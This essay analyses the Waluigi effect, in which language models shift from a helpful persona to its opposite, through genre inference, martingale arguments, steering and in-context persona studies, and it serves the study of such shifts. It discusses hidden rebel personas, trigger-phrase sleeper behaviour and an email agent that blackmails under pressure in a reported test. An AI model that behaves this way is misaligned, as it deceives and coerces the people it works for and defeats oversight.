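The Waluigi effect in the title of Nardo's post is the claim that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. Luigi is a hero of Nintendo's video games and Waluigi is his disreputable counterpart, so Nardo calls the intended character a luigi and its opposite a waluigi.

The main example is a dialogue meant to produce a chatbot that dislikes croissants. Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one. Bob agrees, insults France, and says a full English breakfast is the only one for a patriot. Nardo asks what a reader would make of this on the first page of a novel. Since people don't talk that way about breakfast unless something is wrong, Nardo guesses that the novel is a dystopia in which Bob secretly loves croissants, is deceiving the breakfast police, and will have led an uprising by the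 last chapter. Nardo allows that the dialogue could also come from a romantic comedy or an advertisement, where Bob may mean what he says.

Here the genre determines how to read the character. The same words from Bob are evidence of fear in a dystopia and of taste in an advertisement. Suppose Bob is a secret rebel in 60 percent of dystopias and 1 percent of other texts. If the dialogue raises the probability of a dystopia from 1 percent to 50 percent, the probability that Bob is a rebel rises from about 1.6 percent to about 30 percent, even though he has said only what Alice wanted to hear.

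Nardo adds that the pattern also appears outside fiction. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants leads a reader to expect that users will discuss them, and a law against motorcycle gangs suggests that such gangs exist. The argument therefore fits claim (b) well, since the model only needs to have learned that prohibitions tend to appear near violations and need not take the text for fiction.

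A second argument in Nardo's post doesn't depend on genre. Describing a particular character requires specifying many complicated traits, such as politeness, honesty and political leaning. Once these are specified, describing the character's opposite only requires reversing those traits. The opposite is therefore close to the intended character, at least if distance means the length of the extra description. If the reversal took three more bits, a prior that halves the probability for every bit would make the opposite one eighth as likely as the intended character. A commenter objected that the length of a description depends on the language used. For a well-known character who can be described in a word or two, adding the word "evil" can make up a third of the description.

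The argument also shows less than it seems to, because it concerns only the prior. The chatbot's polite replies are strong evidence against an openly rude character, however short its description. The character could still be a rude one pretending to be polite, but we would need a reason to expect pretence, as we had in the dystopia.

Nardo's remaining argument is that the antagonist is one of the most common stock roles. In *101 Dalmatians*, the kind couple who love dogs and want a family make it easy to guess that someone cruel, rich and hostile to dogs will appear, as Cruella de Vil does. But Cruella is a separate person. A well-drawn hero makes a villain somewhere in the story more likely, which is different from making the hero a secret villain. If anything, a villain elsewhere makes the hero more likely to remain a hero, and a commenter made a similar point about a chatbot that opposes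 a waluigi in its story. The argument is stronger when the cast is small, as in a chat between a user and an Assistant, where few characters could be the antagonist.

Another commenter restated the theory in a form close to the two-level formula. The commenter wrote that to predict a text well, a model first has to predict what kind of text it is. The kind of story is the first layer, and perhaps the more important one, and the mixture of possible characters is the second. On this view, post-training in effect adds a new genre, the conversation between a user and a language model, in which the Assistant has no secret life. A third commenter likewise expected the problem to fade as models were trained on more conversations in which an assistant stayed helpful throughout, because the models would learn that the usual plot turns do not apply there.

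In the formula, such training could either raise the probability the model assigns to the text being an assistant dialogue or make rebels rarer within that genre. Only the second change would help if the dialogue began to resemble a dystopia and the model shifted its probability to that genre.

### Whether rebels are attractors

Nardo went further and conjectured from these arguments that waluigis are attractors, states a conversation tends to fall into and then not leave. A hidden rebel behaves like a loyal character most of the time, so good behaviour never rules him out, but a single act of rebellion permanently rules out the loyal character. Since there is some chance of such an act at every turn, a long enough conversation should end with the model playing the rebel.

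Nardo's evidence was the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot (Sydney), which sometimes turned hostile towards users in early 2023. In the published examples, it went from polite to rude but never back. Commenters disputed this. One had seen Bing go back to being a fairly ordinary assistant, and noted that the user in Nardo's main example never tried to change the subject. Another described a prompted story about an AI called VAUNT. VAUNT often took over the world by force, but in roughly half of the runs it had become benevolent by about the thirtieth event.

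There is also a mathematical objection. Suppose that a model updates by Bayes's rule and writes the next stretch of text $y$ by sampling from its own forecast. Its average belief in a character $c$ afterwards is

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid c,x)}{p(y\mid x)}=p(c\mid x)$$

The forecast $p(y\mid x)$ cancels, and the probabilities $p(y\mid c,x)$ add up to 1. So the expected posterior equals the present belief, which makes the belief a martingale. The probability the model assigns to writing a rebel may rise or fall, but it can't drift upward on average.

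Suppose a model gives probability 0.1 to a character being a hidden rebel, who would reveal himself with probability 0.2 at each turn, and the rest to his being loyal, in which case he never rebels. On the first turn, he reveals himself with probability $0.1\times0.2=0.02$, which would raise the model's belief in a rebel to 1. Otherwise the belief falls to $0.08/0.98$, about 0.082. The expected belief after the turn is $0.02\times1+0.98\times(0.08/0.98)=0.1$, the same as before.

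| Turns | Chance that a rebel has revealed himself | Belief in a rebel if he has not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.099 | 0.001 |

The chance of a revelation never exceeds 0.1, the initial probability of a rebel, however long the conversation. Nardo overlooked that the chance per turn shrinks, because each loyal turn multiplies the odds of a rebel by 0.8. This is weak evidence on any one turn, but it accumulates.

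A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* made the point with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and favours the shorter ones. The commenter took just two programs with equal priors, one that prints random bits and one that prints only zeros. A Bayesian predictor samples a bit from the mixture, updates, and samples again. The probability that the first $n$ bits are all zeros is

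$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot2^{-n}$$

which approaches one half. The zeros program plays the loyal character here, since a single 1 would rule it out for ever. Yet half of all runs stay with it. Sampling bit by bit from the mixture gives the same results as choosing a program at the start and sticking with it, and the same holds for characters.

Nardo accepted the correction and called the original argument "sloppy". In another reply, Nardo wondered whether "attractor" was the right word and described the asymmetry differently, saying that belief in the loyal character grows slowly and can be reversed, while belief in the rebel can jump to certainty with a single token. That description is correct and consistent with the martingale, which allows rare large jumps in one direction and frequent small steps in the other.

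### Limited memory and other exceptions

Nardo falls back on the fact that real models have a finite context window, the maximum amount of text they can take into account. Once a conversation outgrows it, the oldest text drops out, along with any evidence it contained. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, which Nardo posted later in March 2023, contains a toy model of this with two meaningful tokens, friendly and unfriendly. The luigi prints friendly tokens. The waluigi may print either until an unfriendly token appears in the window, and from then on prints only unfriendly ones. In the long run, the window fills with unfriendly tokens and stays that way.

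In the rebel example, a model with a window of ten turns can count at most ten loyal turns, so its belief in a rebel cannot fall below about 0.012. The chance of a revelation then stays at about 0.0024 per turn, so one will eventually come. After it, the rebel keeps producing new evidence of rebellion, which replaces the evidence that drops out of the window.

This rescues the conjecture in principle, but the average wait grows quickly with the length of the window. Once the window is full, the wait is about 420 turns for a window of ten turns, about 3,900 for 20, and over three million for 50. A conversation that fits within the window never loses any evidence, so the effect does not arise. Nardo's *Remarks* put GPT-4's window at 32,768 tokens, and many later models accept far more. Nardo also conceded that the transition is not inevitable even with a short window, because a model can get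 stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

A more promising defence of the conjecture is that the model updates badly. One commenter suggested that many small updates are harder to keep track of than a single large one. Suppose the model in the example recognises a rebellious act but learns nothing from loyal turns. Its belief in a rebel then stays at 0.1, and the chance of a revelation stays at 0.02 per turn. After 50 turns, the rebel has appeared in about 64 percent of conversations, compared with at most 10 percent for the ideal reasoner. It would take experiments to find out whether real models make this kind of error.

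The sampling method can also upset the balance. Many systems raise each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes likely continuations even likelier, while a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If one treats a whole turn in the example as a single choice, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of an immediate revelation from 2 percent to 0.04 percent, and the average belief in a rebel after one turn falls from 0.1 to 0.082. A temperature of 2 raises the chance to 12.5 percent and the average belief to 0.196. So a low temperature favours whichever character is already more likely, whether loyal or rebel.

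The most important exception for persona shifts is text that the model did not write. The identity above averages over the model's own forecast, but text from users, websites and incoming emails isn't drawn from that forecast. If a user writes something five times as likely in a story with a rebel as in one without, the belief rises from 0.1 to 0.36, and later messages need not lower it. The researchers in the blackmail study wrote the emails, so the martingale doesn't limit how far the emails could move the model's belief about the character or the genre. It rules out only the explanation that an ideal predictor drifts toward playing a villain just by generating more text.

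Another of Nardo's replies also depends on user text. Training may already have eliminated the rebels who slip at random, leaving only those who stay in character until they meet a particular phrase. Loyal turns would then be no evidence against the remaining rebels, because they behave just as loyal characters do until they meet the phrase. But they would emerge only if someone supplied it.

Nardo took this as a reason to expect post-training to make matters worse. Human raters reward good behaviour, and a hidden rebel behaves well while they are watching, so in Nardo's view training selects for rebels along with loyal characters. Commenters answered that training lowers the weight of every rebel who sometimes slips, in proportion to how often he slips. A rebel who never slips receives the same reward as a loyal character, so on this simple picture post-training leaves the ratio between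 the two unchanged. It therefore fails to remove the most careful rebels, but that alone does not support Nardo's conclusion that such training is "irreparably inadequate".

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version of the Waluigi effect by a different route. They do not average the characters' forecasts. They multiply them, each raised to a weight $\beta_i$:

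$$P(o)\propto\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

Here $o$ is an outcome, such as the next token, and the weights add up to 1. If the weight of the luigi component rises but the combined distribution $P$ must stay almost the same, other weights have to change to offset this. Either components that agree with the luigi lose weight, or one that opposes it gains weight.

Assuming that overall behaviour hardly changes nearly assumes the conclusion, because the extra waluigi weight then only offsets the extra luigi weight, and the model as a whole is about as well behaved as before. Lee and colleagues motivate the assumption by pointing out that developers often penalise a model during fine-tuning for straying far from the original. This is true of some training, but a prompt is usually meant to change behaviour a good deal. They also stress that "persona" and "Waluigi" are only heuristic names for parts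 of a probability distribution, and that these parts may not match anything recognisable inside a trained network.

### When the plot corrupts the character

A story can reveal that a character was a rebel all along, but it can also change a character who was sincere. Marks and colleagues discuss this second case as a possible gap in their own persona selection model. They suggest that a language model may simulate a whole story in which the Assistant is only one character, and that the story may go badly. The Assistant might be sincerely helpful at first and later become corrupt, as in *Breaking Bad*, or be a sleeper agent without knowing it, as in *The Manchurian Candidate*. They call the influence of such a plot on the Assistant "narrative agency".

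This is troubling because the Assistant never planned it, so someone who could read all of its intentions at the start would find nothing wrong. The trouble would come from the plot, or from an implied author who favors tragedy. Marks and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that plots, like characters, come from the training data, because many of the same tools may then work for studying them.

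The two-level model can let the character change from scene to scene. The genre then sets the probability of each change, $p(c_{t+1}\mid c_t,g)$, where $t$ numbers the scenes. Suppose one story in ten is a tragedy of corruption, in which a loyal assistant turns bad with probability 0.05 per scene and never recovers, and in all other stories he stays loyal. The probability that he has turned bad rises from zero at the start to about 0.064 after 20 scenes. This is a real drift towards bad behaviour, and an ideal Bayesian would show it too. The martingale property still holds for the belief about genre, because the genre is fixed, but not for the belief about the character's present state, because that state can change.

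Nardo's conjecture could therefore be true in a different form. If heroes in every kind of story had some chance of becoming corrupt and none of being redeemed, they would all end up corrupt, whatever the size of the context window. If corruption had probability 0.02 per scene and redemption 0.01, two thirds of characters would be corrupt in the long run. The outcome depends on how often characters change in each direction. One commenter on Nardo's post thought that good characters turn out bad more often than the reverse. Others listed redeemed villains, among them Gru in *Despicable Me*, and a stock plot that fans call the heel–face turn, but nobody counted how often each kind of change occurs.

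There is little direct evidence for narrative agency. Marks and colleagues mention it as one possible explanation of their coin-flip test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message with the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The model may have learned to predict stories that turn out well for the Assistant. They also give two other possible explanations: the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, or the network has preferences of its own. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and a story that turns out well for the Assistant is very different from one that corrupts it.

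The distinction affects how to read the blackmail result. On one reading, the emails made it more likely that Alex, the email agent, had been a schemer all along. On the other, Alex began as a decent assistant and the plot drove it to a desperate act, as happens to decent characters in fiction. The first reading predicts signs of scheming before the crisis, perhaps in how the model handles routine emails, while the second predicts good conduct until the pressure begins.

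### Which characters, and which genres?

A model's forecast can be split into characters or genres in many ways, as Nardo points out in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, but the argument so far has assumed one definite split. The 0.36 probability of blackmail came from a thriller with weight 0.91 and an office record with weight 0.09. It could equally come from a single genre in which blackmail has probability 0.36, or from two genres with weights 0.36 and 0.64, where blackmail always happens in the first and never in the second.

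Any language model can be split into simulated processes in at least two ways. In one, the model simulates a single process, itself. In the other, it simulates a separate process for every possible text, and each process prints only its own text. Both splits obey Bayes's rule exactly. In the second, every new word eliminates the texts that do not match it, and the rest keep their relative weights. So every model updates like a Bayesian over some set of characters, and saying so is uninformative until someone specifies the characters. Nardo concludes that the theory, as it stands, is "either ill-defined, trivial, or arbitrary".

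Nardo's example is a prompt in which Alice tosses a coin 100 times. The model's forecast assigns equal probability to all sequences except two, which get more. This forecast fits two descriptions equally well: a mixture of three coins, one fair and two biased, or a single peculiar coin that behaves fairly about 90 percent of the time.

Multiplying characters instead of averaging them doesn't help. Lee and colleagues prove that, under their rule, any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of distinct components.

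A practical answer is to prefer whichever split helps people predict the model. If historians of the late Roman Republic are the best at guessing how a model will continue a conversation between Caesar and Cicero, it makes sense to speak of a Caesar and a Cicero. Nardo agrees that one should consult the historians, but also hopes to find an objective structure in the model that singles out one split. Physicists face a similar problem in quantum mechanics, where the same state can be written as a sum in many ways. Nardo proposes to adapt their solutions, but the *Remarks* do not do so.

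The same objection applies to genres. Nothing in the two-level formula requires $g$ to stand for thrillers and office records, and Nardo's two trivial splits would fit it as well. But genres have one advantage in that people sorted texts into them long before language models existed. Researchers can label a collection of documents and measure how often each cue and each kind of character occurs under each label before testing whether the model's behaviour follows those frequencies. The labels are imperfect, but they don't come from the model, so the prediction could turn out wrong. Characters can be labelled this way too, though ready-made catalogues of them are rare.

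The network's internal states might also help us choose between explanations that otherwise fit equally well. If some internal state tracks whether a text is a thriller, and changing that state changes the character, then the split into genres describes how the model produces its predictions as well as the predictions themselves.

Without either kind of anchor, the explanation can become circular. Calling the blackmail scenario a thriller because it ends in blackmail doesn't explain the blackmail. Likewise, a genre defined as "texts in which a cornered AI strikes back" would predict the behaviour extremely well, but only because the definition includes it. The genre-inference hypothesis can explain the behaviour only if a reader could recognise the scenario as a thriller from the preceding emails alone.

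## How quickly evidence in the context changes a persona

Text from a user can change a model's belief about a character, but the formulas so far don't give the amount of text needed. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured this for personas and fitted a short equation to the results.

The researchers used five sets of 1,000 questions, one set for each persona: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each question presents a statement and asks whether the model would say it. "Yes" fits the persona in half of the questions and "no" in the other half, so a model can't match the persona just by agreeing with everything. Before the test question, the researchers placed a chat of up to 128 other questions in which the assistant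 answered as the persona would. They recorded the probability that the model gave to the persona's answer to the test question.

The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion parameters. Without examples, it gave the persona's answers a low probability. The first few examples changed this probability little, but with more examples it rose quickly and levelled off near 100 percent.

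The researchers also used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations. They found a persona's direction by averaging the activations when questions came with the persona's answers, then subtracting the average when they came with the opposite answers. They could then add or subtract this direction at any strength $m$ and combine it with any number of examples.

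### How the evidence adds up

The equation compares two hypotheses, the persona $c$ and its complement $c'$, which covers every other way of answering. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes's rule into addition:

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts log odds back into a probability. Log odds of −2, 0 and 2 correspond to probabilities of about 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88, respectively.

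The first term on the right, the prior log odds, is a constant $b$ because it doesn't depend on the examples. For the other term, Bigelow and colleagues assume that every answer that contradicts a hypothesis lowers that hypothesis's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. All $N$ answers in the prompt fit the persona, so they lower only the log-likelihood of $c'$. The evidence for the persona should then grow in proportion to $N$, with each example multiplying the odds by the same factor.

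Real models learn more slowly than that. Earlier studies of prompts with many examples found that a model's loss on the $n$th example falls roughly as $A/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Bigelow and colleagues let each example's contribution shrink at this rate. Adding up the contributions of $N$ examples gives

$$\int_0^N \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}\,dn=\frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

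Here $\gamma$ sets the overall strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ sets the discount. If $\alpha$ were 0, there would be no discount.

The discount comes from observed learning curves, not from Bayes's rule. An ideal reasoner with only these two hypotheses and independent examples would have no reason to apply it. It may be justified because the examples overlap. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the equation for a different task, attributes the diminishing returns to correlated observations. Two statements about the same attitude provide less evidence than two about unrelated attitudes, just as a second email about the same affair barely changes the odds that the text is a thriller.

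### Why steering acts like a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues assume that a network's activations $v$ are a weighted sum of directions, one per concept, which are roughly at right angles to each other. If $d$ is the persona's direction, a simple classifier can read the log odds of the persona from $d\cdot v$ plus a constant. Steering replaces $v$ with $v+m\,d$, and

$$d\cdot(v+m\,d)=d\cdot v+m\lVert d\rVert^2$$

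The added term doesn't depend on the text, so it shifts the log odds by the same amount for every prompt. A change in the prior odds would have the same effect. The full equation is therefore

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering. In theory $a$ follows from the length of $d$, but the measured steering direction only approximates $d$, so the researchers fit $a$ to the data as well.

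Calling the shift a "prior" is partly a choice of words, because calling it a fixed amount of extra evidence would give the same equation. The testable claim is that the effects of steering and of the examples add, so a given steering strength changes the log odds by the same amount after 50 examples as after none.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar rule for individual tokens in a simplified model. Steering with strength $m$ multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by $e^{m M(z)}$ and then rescales, where $M(z)$ measures how strongly the token favours the concept. The log odds between tokens therefore change linearly with $m$. This rule alone couldn't explain the persona results, because a fixed boost to "yes" would help on half of the questions and hurt on the other half. The steering direction has to affect something closer to the persona than to the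 word.

### A sudden change from gradual evidence

Suppose, with invented parameters, that $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, so that the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. The last column includes steering that raises the log odds by 2.

| Examples | Log odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
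| 4 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

The 36th example adds only 0.08 to the log odds, compared with 1 for the first, but it raises the probability by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4. The sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so most of the evidence arrives before the behaviour visibly changes. A tester who stopped after four examples would see a probability of 2 percent and might conclude that the examples had no effect.

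How sudden the change looks also depends on the graph's scale. The rise from 0.12 to 0.88 takes 48 more examples, so it looks gradual on a linear scale, but it spans only two steps on a scale where each step doubles the number of examples.

The crossover is the number of examples at which the persona becomes as likely as not. Setting the log odds to zero gives

$$N^*=\left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

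as long as the persona starts out less likely than not. In the example, steering worth +2 moves the crossover from 36 to 16, and steering worth −2 moves it to 64. The same push can have very different visible effects. With no examples, steering worth +2 raises the probability from 0.2 to 1.8 percent, but after 25 examples it raises it from 27 to 73 percent.

### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four parameters $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ separately for each model and persona. Each fit used 725 averages, one for every combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples, and each average covered 100 randomly chosen prompts. To test the equation, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the results there from the rest. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas,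 and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97.

The results were similar for other models. The correlations for probabilities and crossovers were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times the size of the main model, also reached 0.98 for probabilities, but it adopted the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model was already fairly likely to claim, such as an interest in science or music. The equation also fit a task that didn't involve personas, with a correlation of 0.96 when the model had to learn swapped labels for the tone of financial news.

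The held-out test covers only new steering strengths, for a persona, a model and numbers of examples already used in the fit, so it doesn't show whether the fit can predict when a new persona will take over. A high correlation is also fairly easy to get, because the probabilities run from near zero to near one and many S-shaped curves with adjustable parameters would follow them closely.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, made a similar comparison without steering. They derived a related curve from Bayes's rule and compared it with three curves that have no Bayesian basis. They tested seven chat models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, on tasks that included three personality questionnaires. The average error, relative to the average probability, was 0.163 for the Bayesian curve, 0.160 for a logistic curve, and 0.164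 and 0.168 for two power laws. The Bayesian curve extrapolated better on GINC, Xie and colleagues' synthetic dataset. Fitted to only the first 5 percent of each learning curve, it had an error of 0.049 on the rest, compared with 0.062 for the next best. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian updating, but say they haven't proved that it occurs.

The S-shape is therefore weak evidence for the Bayesian account. The additive effect of steering is a more distinctive prediction, but it holds only over a limited range. At large steering strengths, the probability of the persona's answer returned to about 50 percent, even with many examples, although it should approach 100 percent according to the equation. Steering had no clear effect on another small model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

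Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues offer a possible reason for the breakdown in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026). They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of random numbers and examined how it represented the distribution the numbers came from. The activations for different averages lay along a curve, so moving them in a straight line from one average towards another took them off the curve. When they steered the model halfway from an average of 300 to one of 700, it predicted numbers centred on 500 but spread too widely. If personas have a similar geometry, steering changes other things along with the prior, and stronger steering changes them more.

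### Training and the starting point

In a chat model, the constant $b$ reflects post-training as well as the pretraining text. Arora and colleagues fitted their curve to both the base and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The chat version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour and for the three personality traits, but with enough examples their posterior probabilities still approached 1. In terms of Bigelow and colleagues' equation, post-training made $b$ more negative but did not remove the effect of evidence.

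In the invented example, lowering $b$ from −6 to −12 raises the crossover from 36 examples to 144. Because of the discount, doubling the initial resistance quadruples the number of examples needed. That could be enough protection in a short chat, but much less so for a model that reads very long documents.

GINC allows a check on whether a fitted constant can reasonably be called a prior, because its five sources are equally common by design. The priors that Arora and colleagues recovered from models trained on it were noisy but roughly equal. When they trained these models further on text from one favoured source, its prior rose abruptly after a certain amount of training, and larger models needed more training before this happened. Further training can also change more than the prior. When they instead trained the models to prefer that source's text over the others', what the models had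 learned about every source changed, and all the curves fitted less well.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues propose that $b$ also depends on a hypothesis's complexity, with simpler ones starting ahead:

$$b_k=b_0-\lambda\,C(H_k)$$

$C(H_k)$ is the number of bits needed to describe hypothesis $k$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per bit. In the experiment, 16 words were arranged in a grid or a ring, and Llama-3.1-8B was shown long walks in which each step went to a neighbouring word. The grid takes 96 bits to describe and the ring 64, and the model needed more context to learn the grid. Applied to personas, this would support Nardo's suggestion that characters with short descriptions are easier to reach. But two graphs can't establish a general rule, because some value of $\lambda$ will fit any result in which the grid starts out less probable than the ring. The graphs also differ in more than description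 length, since words in the grid have up to four neighbours and words in the ring have two.

### Averages and single conversations

An average probability of 50 percent can mean that the probability is about 50 percent for every prompt, or that half of the prompts make the model fully adopt the persona and the other half have no effect. The equation for personas describes averages, and Bigelow and colleagues report that it fits the averages better than it fits the raw data.

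Some of the same researchers had also seen this in an earlier study, *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023). They showed GPT-3.5 a list of coin flips that repeated a simple pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, and asked whether a random process had produced it. The model was confident that short lists were random, but beyond a certain length it became equally confident that they were not. This happened with all nine patterns they tried, though at different lengths. When one version of the model was asked to continue a list, it similarly went from producing random-looking flips to repeating the pattern.

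Bayes's rule predicts such a switch. A fair coin produces any particular list of $n$ flips with probability $2^{-n}$, while a process that repeats a fixed pattern produces the matching list with certainty, so each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds of the pattern. If the prior odds are about one in a million, or $2^{-20}$, the probability of the pattern is 0.06 after 16 flips, 0.5 after 20 and 0.94 after 24. This calculation gives every flip its full weight, and nearly all of the change happens in the eight flips between the 16th and the 24th.

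The researchers took the sharp switches as a sign that the model picks the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over several. The calculation shows that averaging over hypotheses can also produce a fairly sharp S-curve, so the shape alone isn't enough to tell which the model does. Pure selection would make the change happen between one flip and the next. Their warning holds either way, because averaging over many prompts can turn abrupt changes into a smooth curve. A user's single conversation may change character much faster than the average curve does.

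### From questionnaires to stories

Bigelow and colleagues measured only whether the model agreed with statements, not whether it acted on them. A model that says it would manipulate people might not do so when it has an email account. Agreement also doesn't show what the model treats as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined Llama 3.3 70B in the roles of 15 historical figures. With an instruction at the start of the conversation, the model adopted the figure's identity in every case, but its internal representations of truth did not shift to match. This is consistent with the genre-inference hypothesis, which concerns what a character says and does, but it means that "belief in a persona" should not be read as the model coming to share the persona's opinions.

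Ordinary text also doesn't come in equal units of evidence that $N$ could count. One sentence can reveal more than the ten pages before it, and later sentences can point the other way. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rate, after every sentence of a story, how well various emotions or genres applied. In one story, the rating for happiness fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there. They note that how fast evidence builds up varies so much between texts that it is hard to model directly. Their method could show when a model begins to rate a text as a thriller, but not whether the characters it writes then change too.

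*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) gives a rough idea of how quickly this change happens in free text. G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct play a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and answer a question about looking at the stars in each role. G. then measured the average surprise of each answer's tokens under the same model, both with the role's instructions and with instructions that described only a helpful assistant. Over roughly the first 20 tokens, surprise was two to three times as high with the assistant instructions, and by the 80th token the gap had narrowed. G. tentatively reads this as belief moving away from the Assistant and towards the role. However, the model may have been picking up the answer's vocabulary and rhythm without inferring anything about a character, and the test covers only one question and three roles.

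Sarfati and colleagues tested how a model adjusts to a new source of numbers by switching from a source with an average of 300 to one with an average of 700 after 1,000 numbers. The centre of the model's forecast moved quickly to the new average, and the spread returned to normal after about 300 numbers. A reasoner certain that a single source had produced the whole list would have needed about 1,000 further numbers just to become undecided between the two. The model behaved as though sources can change partway through a text. If the same is true of characters, a long record of good conduct protects a persona less than simply adding up the evidence would suggest.

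The equation for personas has no variable for genre, and its examples are the character's own answers. To adapt it, one could let $N$ count cues such as affairs and deadlines, and let the log odds compare a thriller with an office record. If the AI commits blackmail at rate $q$ in thrillers and $p_0$ in office records, the predicted rate is

$$p=p_0+(q-p_0)\,\sigma\!\left(b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\right)$$

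Kowalyshyn and colleagues use a formula of this form for accuracy on their graphs. With the earlier invented rates of 0.4 and 0.001, and the same $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ as in the table, the blackmail rate is 0.05 after 16 cues, 0.20 after 36 and 0.35 after 64. It never exceeds 0.4, whereas the persona curves approach 1.

A schemer who only sometimes resorts to blackmail would also produce a ceiling on the blackmail rate. The ceiling therefore supports the genre explanation only if it matches a rate of blackmail that researchers measured in thrillers beforehand.

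### Choosing the evidence

Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, work in the opposite direction. They start from a behaviour and look for the context that makes it most likely. This matters for safety testing because nobody can try every prompt. Suppose that a model is exactly a mixture of hypotheses $k$, and that a tester gives each possible continuation a score. In the simplest case, where the hypotheses themselves ignore earlier tokens, the expected score after a prompt $z$ is

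$$J(z)=\sum_k \mu(k)\,p(k\mid z)$$

where $\mu(k)$ is the average score of the continuations that hypothesis $k$ produces. The prompt affects the result only through the posterior, so the task is to find a prompt that moves belief towards high-scoring hypotheses.

Posterior Prefix Tuning first has the model generate 5,000 long sequences without a prompt. The token frequencies in each sequence reveal one hypothesis, sampled according to the model's prior. The method then searches for the mix of prompt tokens that would give the most weight to the high-scoring samples, and converts that mix into an actual prompt. The search doesn't require running the model, and the same samples can be reused for any behaviour.

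Baker and colleagues tested the method on small transformers with a vocabulary of two tokens, with mixed results. In one test, they searched for prompts that would make the model produce correctly balanced brackets. With prompts of six tokens, one variant of the method found the best of the 64 possible prompts in all ten runs. With prompts of 50 tokens, no variant scored above about 0.02, while an existing method that searches using the network's gradients scored 0.61.

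They acknowledge that real language models at best loosely fit the assumption of an exact mixture. Personas and genres pose a further problem because counting tokens would not identify a character or a plot, as it can identify a hypothesis in these small models, where each hypothesis is just a coin's bias or a table of transitions.

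## Whether models really update like Bayesians

Curves that rise like a Bayesian posterior are only weak evidence that a model updates like a Bayesian, since many other rules produce similar curves. Any model is trivially Bayesian over some set of hypotheses, so stricter tests have to fix in advance what counts as Bayesian. Researchers can look for a property that every Bayesian would show on a certain kind of data, use artificial data for which the correct posterior is known, or check whether a model's own probabilities agree with one another.

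### Forecasting the hundredth patient

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, imagine a clinical trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If nothing distinguishes the remaining patients, the forecast for patient 51 should equal the forecast for patient 100. With $z_1 \ldots z_n$ for the results so far, the condition is

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_1 \ldots z_n)=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_1 \ldots z_n)$$

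for every $k$. They call this the martingale property. It follows from the earlier result that a Bayesian's average belief stays put while it generates text, as long as each item depends only on the hypothesis and not on its place in the list. To test it, one lets the model invent further patients and checks whether its average forecast moves. If it does, the model has in effect learned something from data that it made up.

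The property is necessary for exchangeability, which means that the order of the data doesn't affect their probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that a predictor that ignores order makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian who assumes the items are independent draws from one unknown source. A model that clearly fails the test on such data is therefore not Bayesian in this sense.

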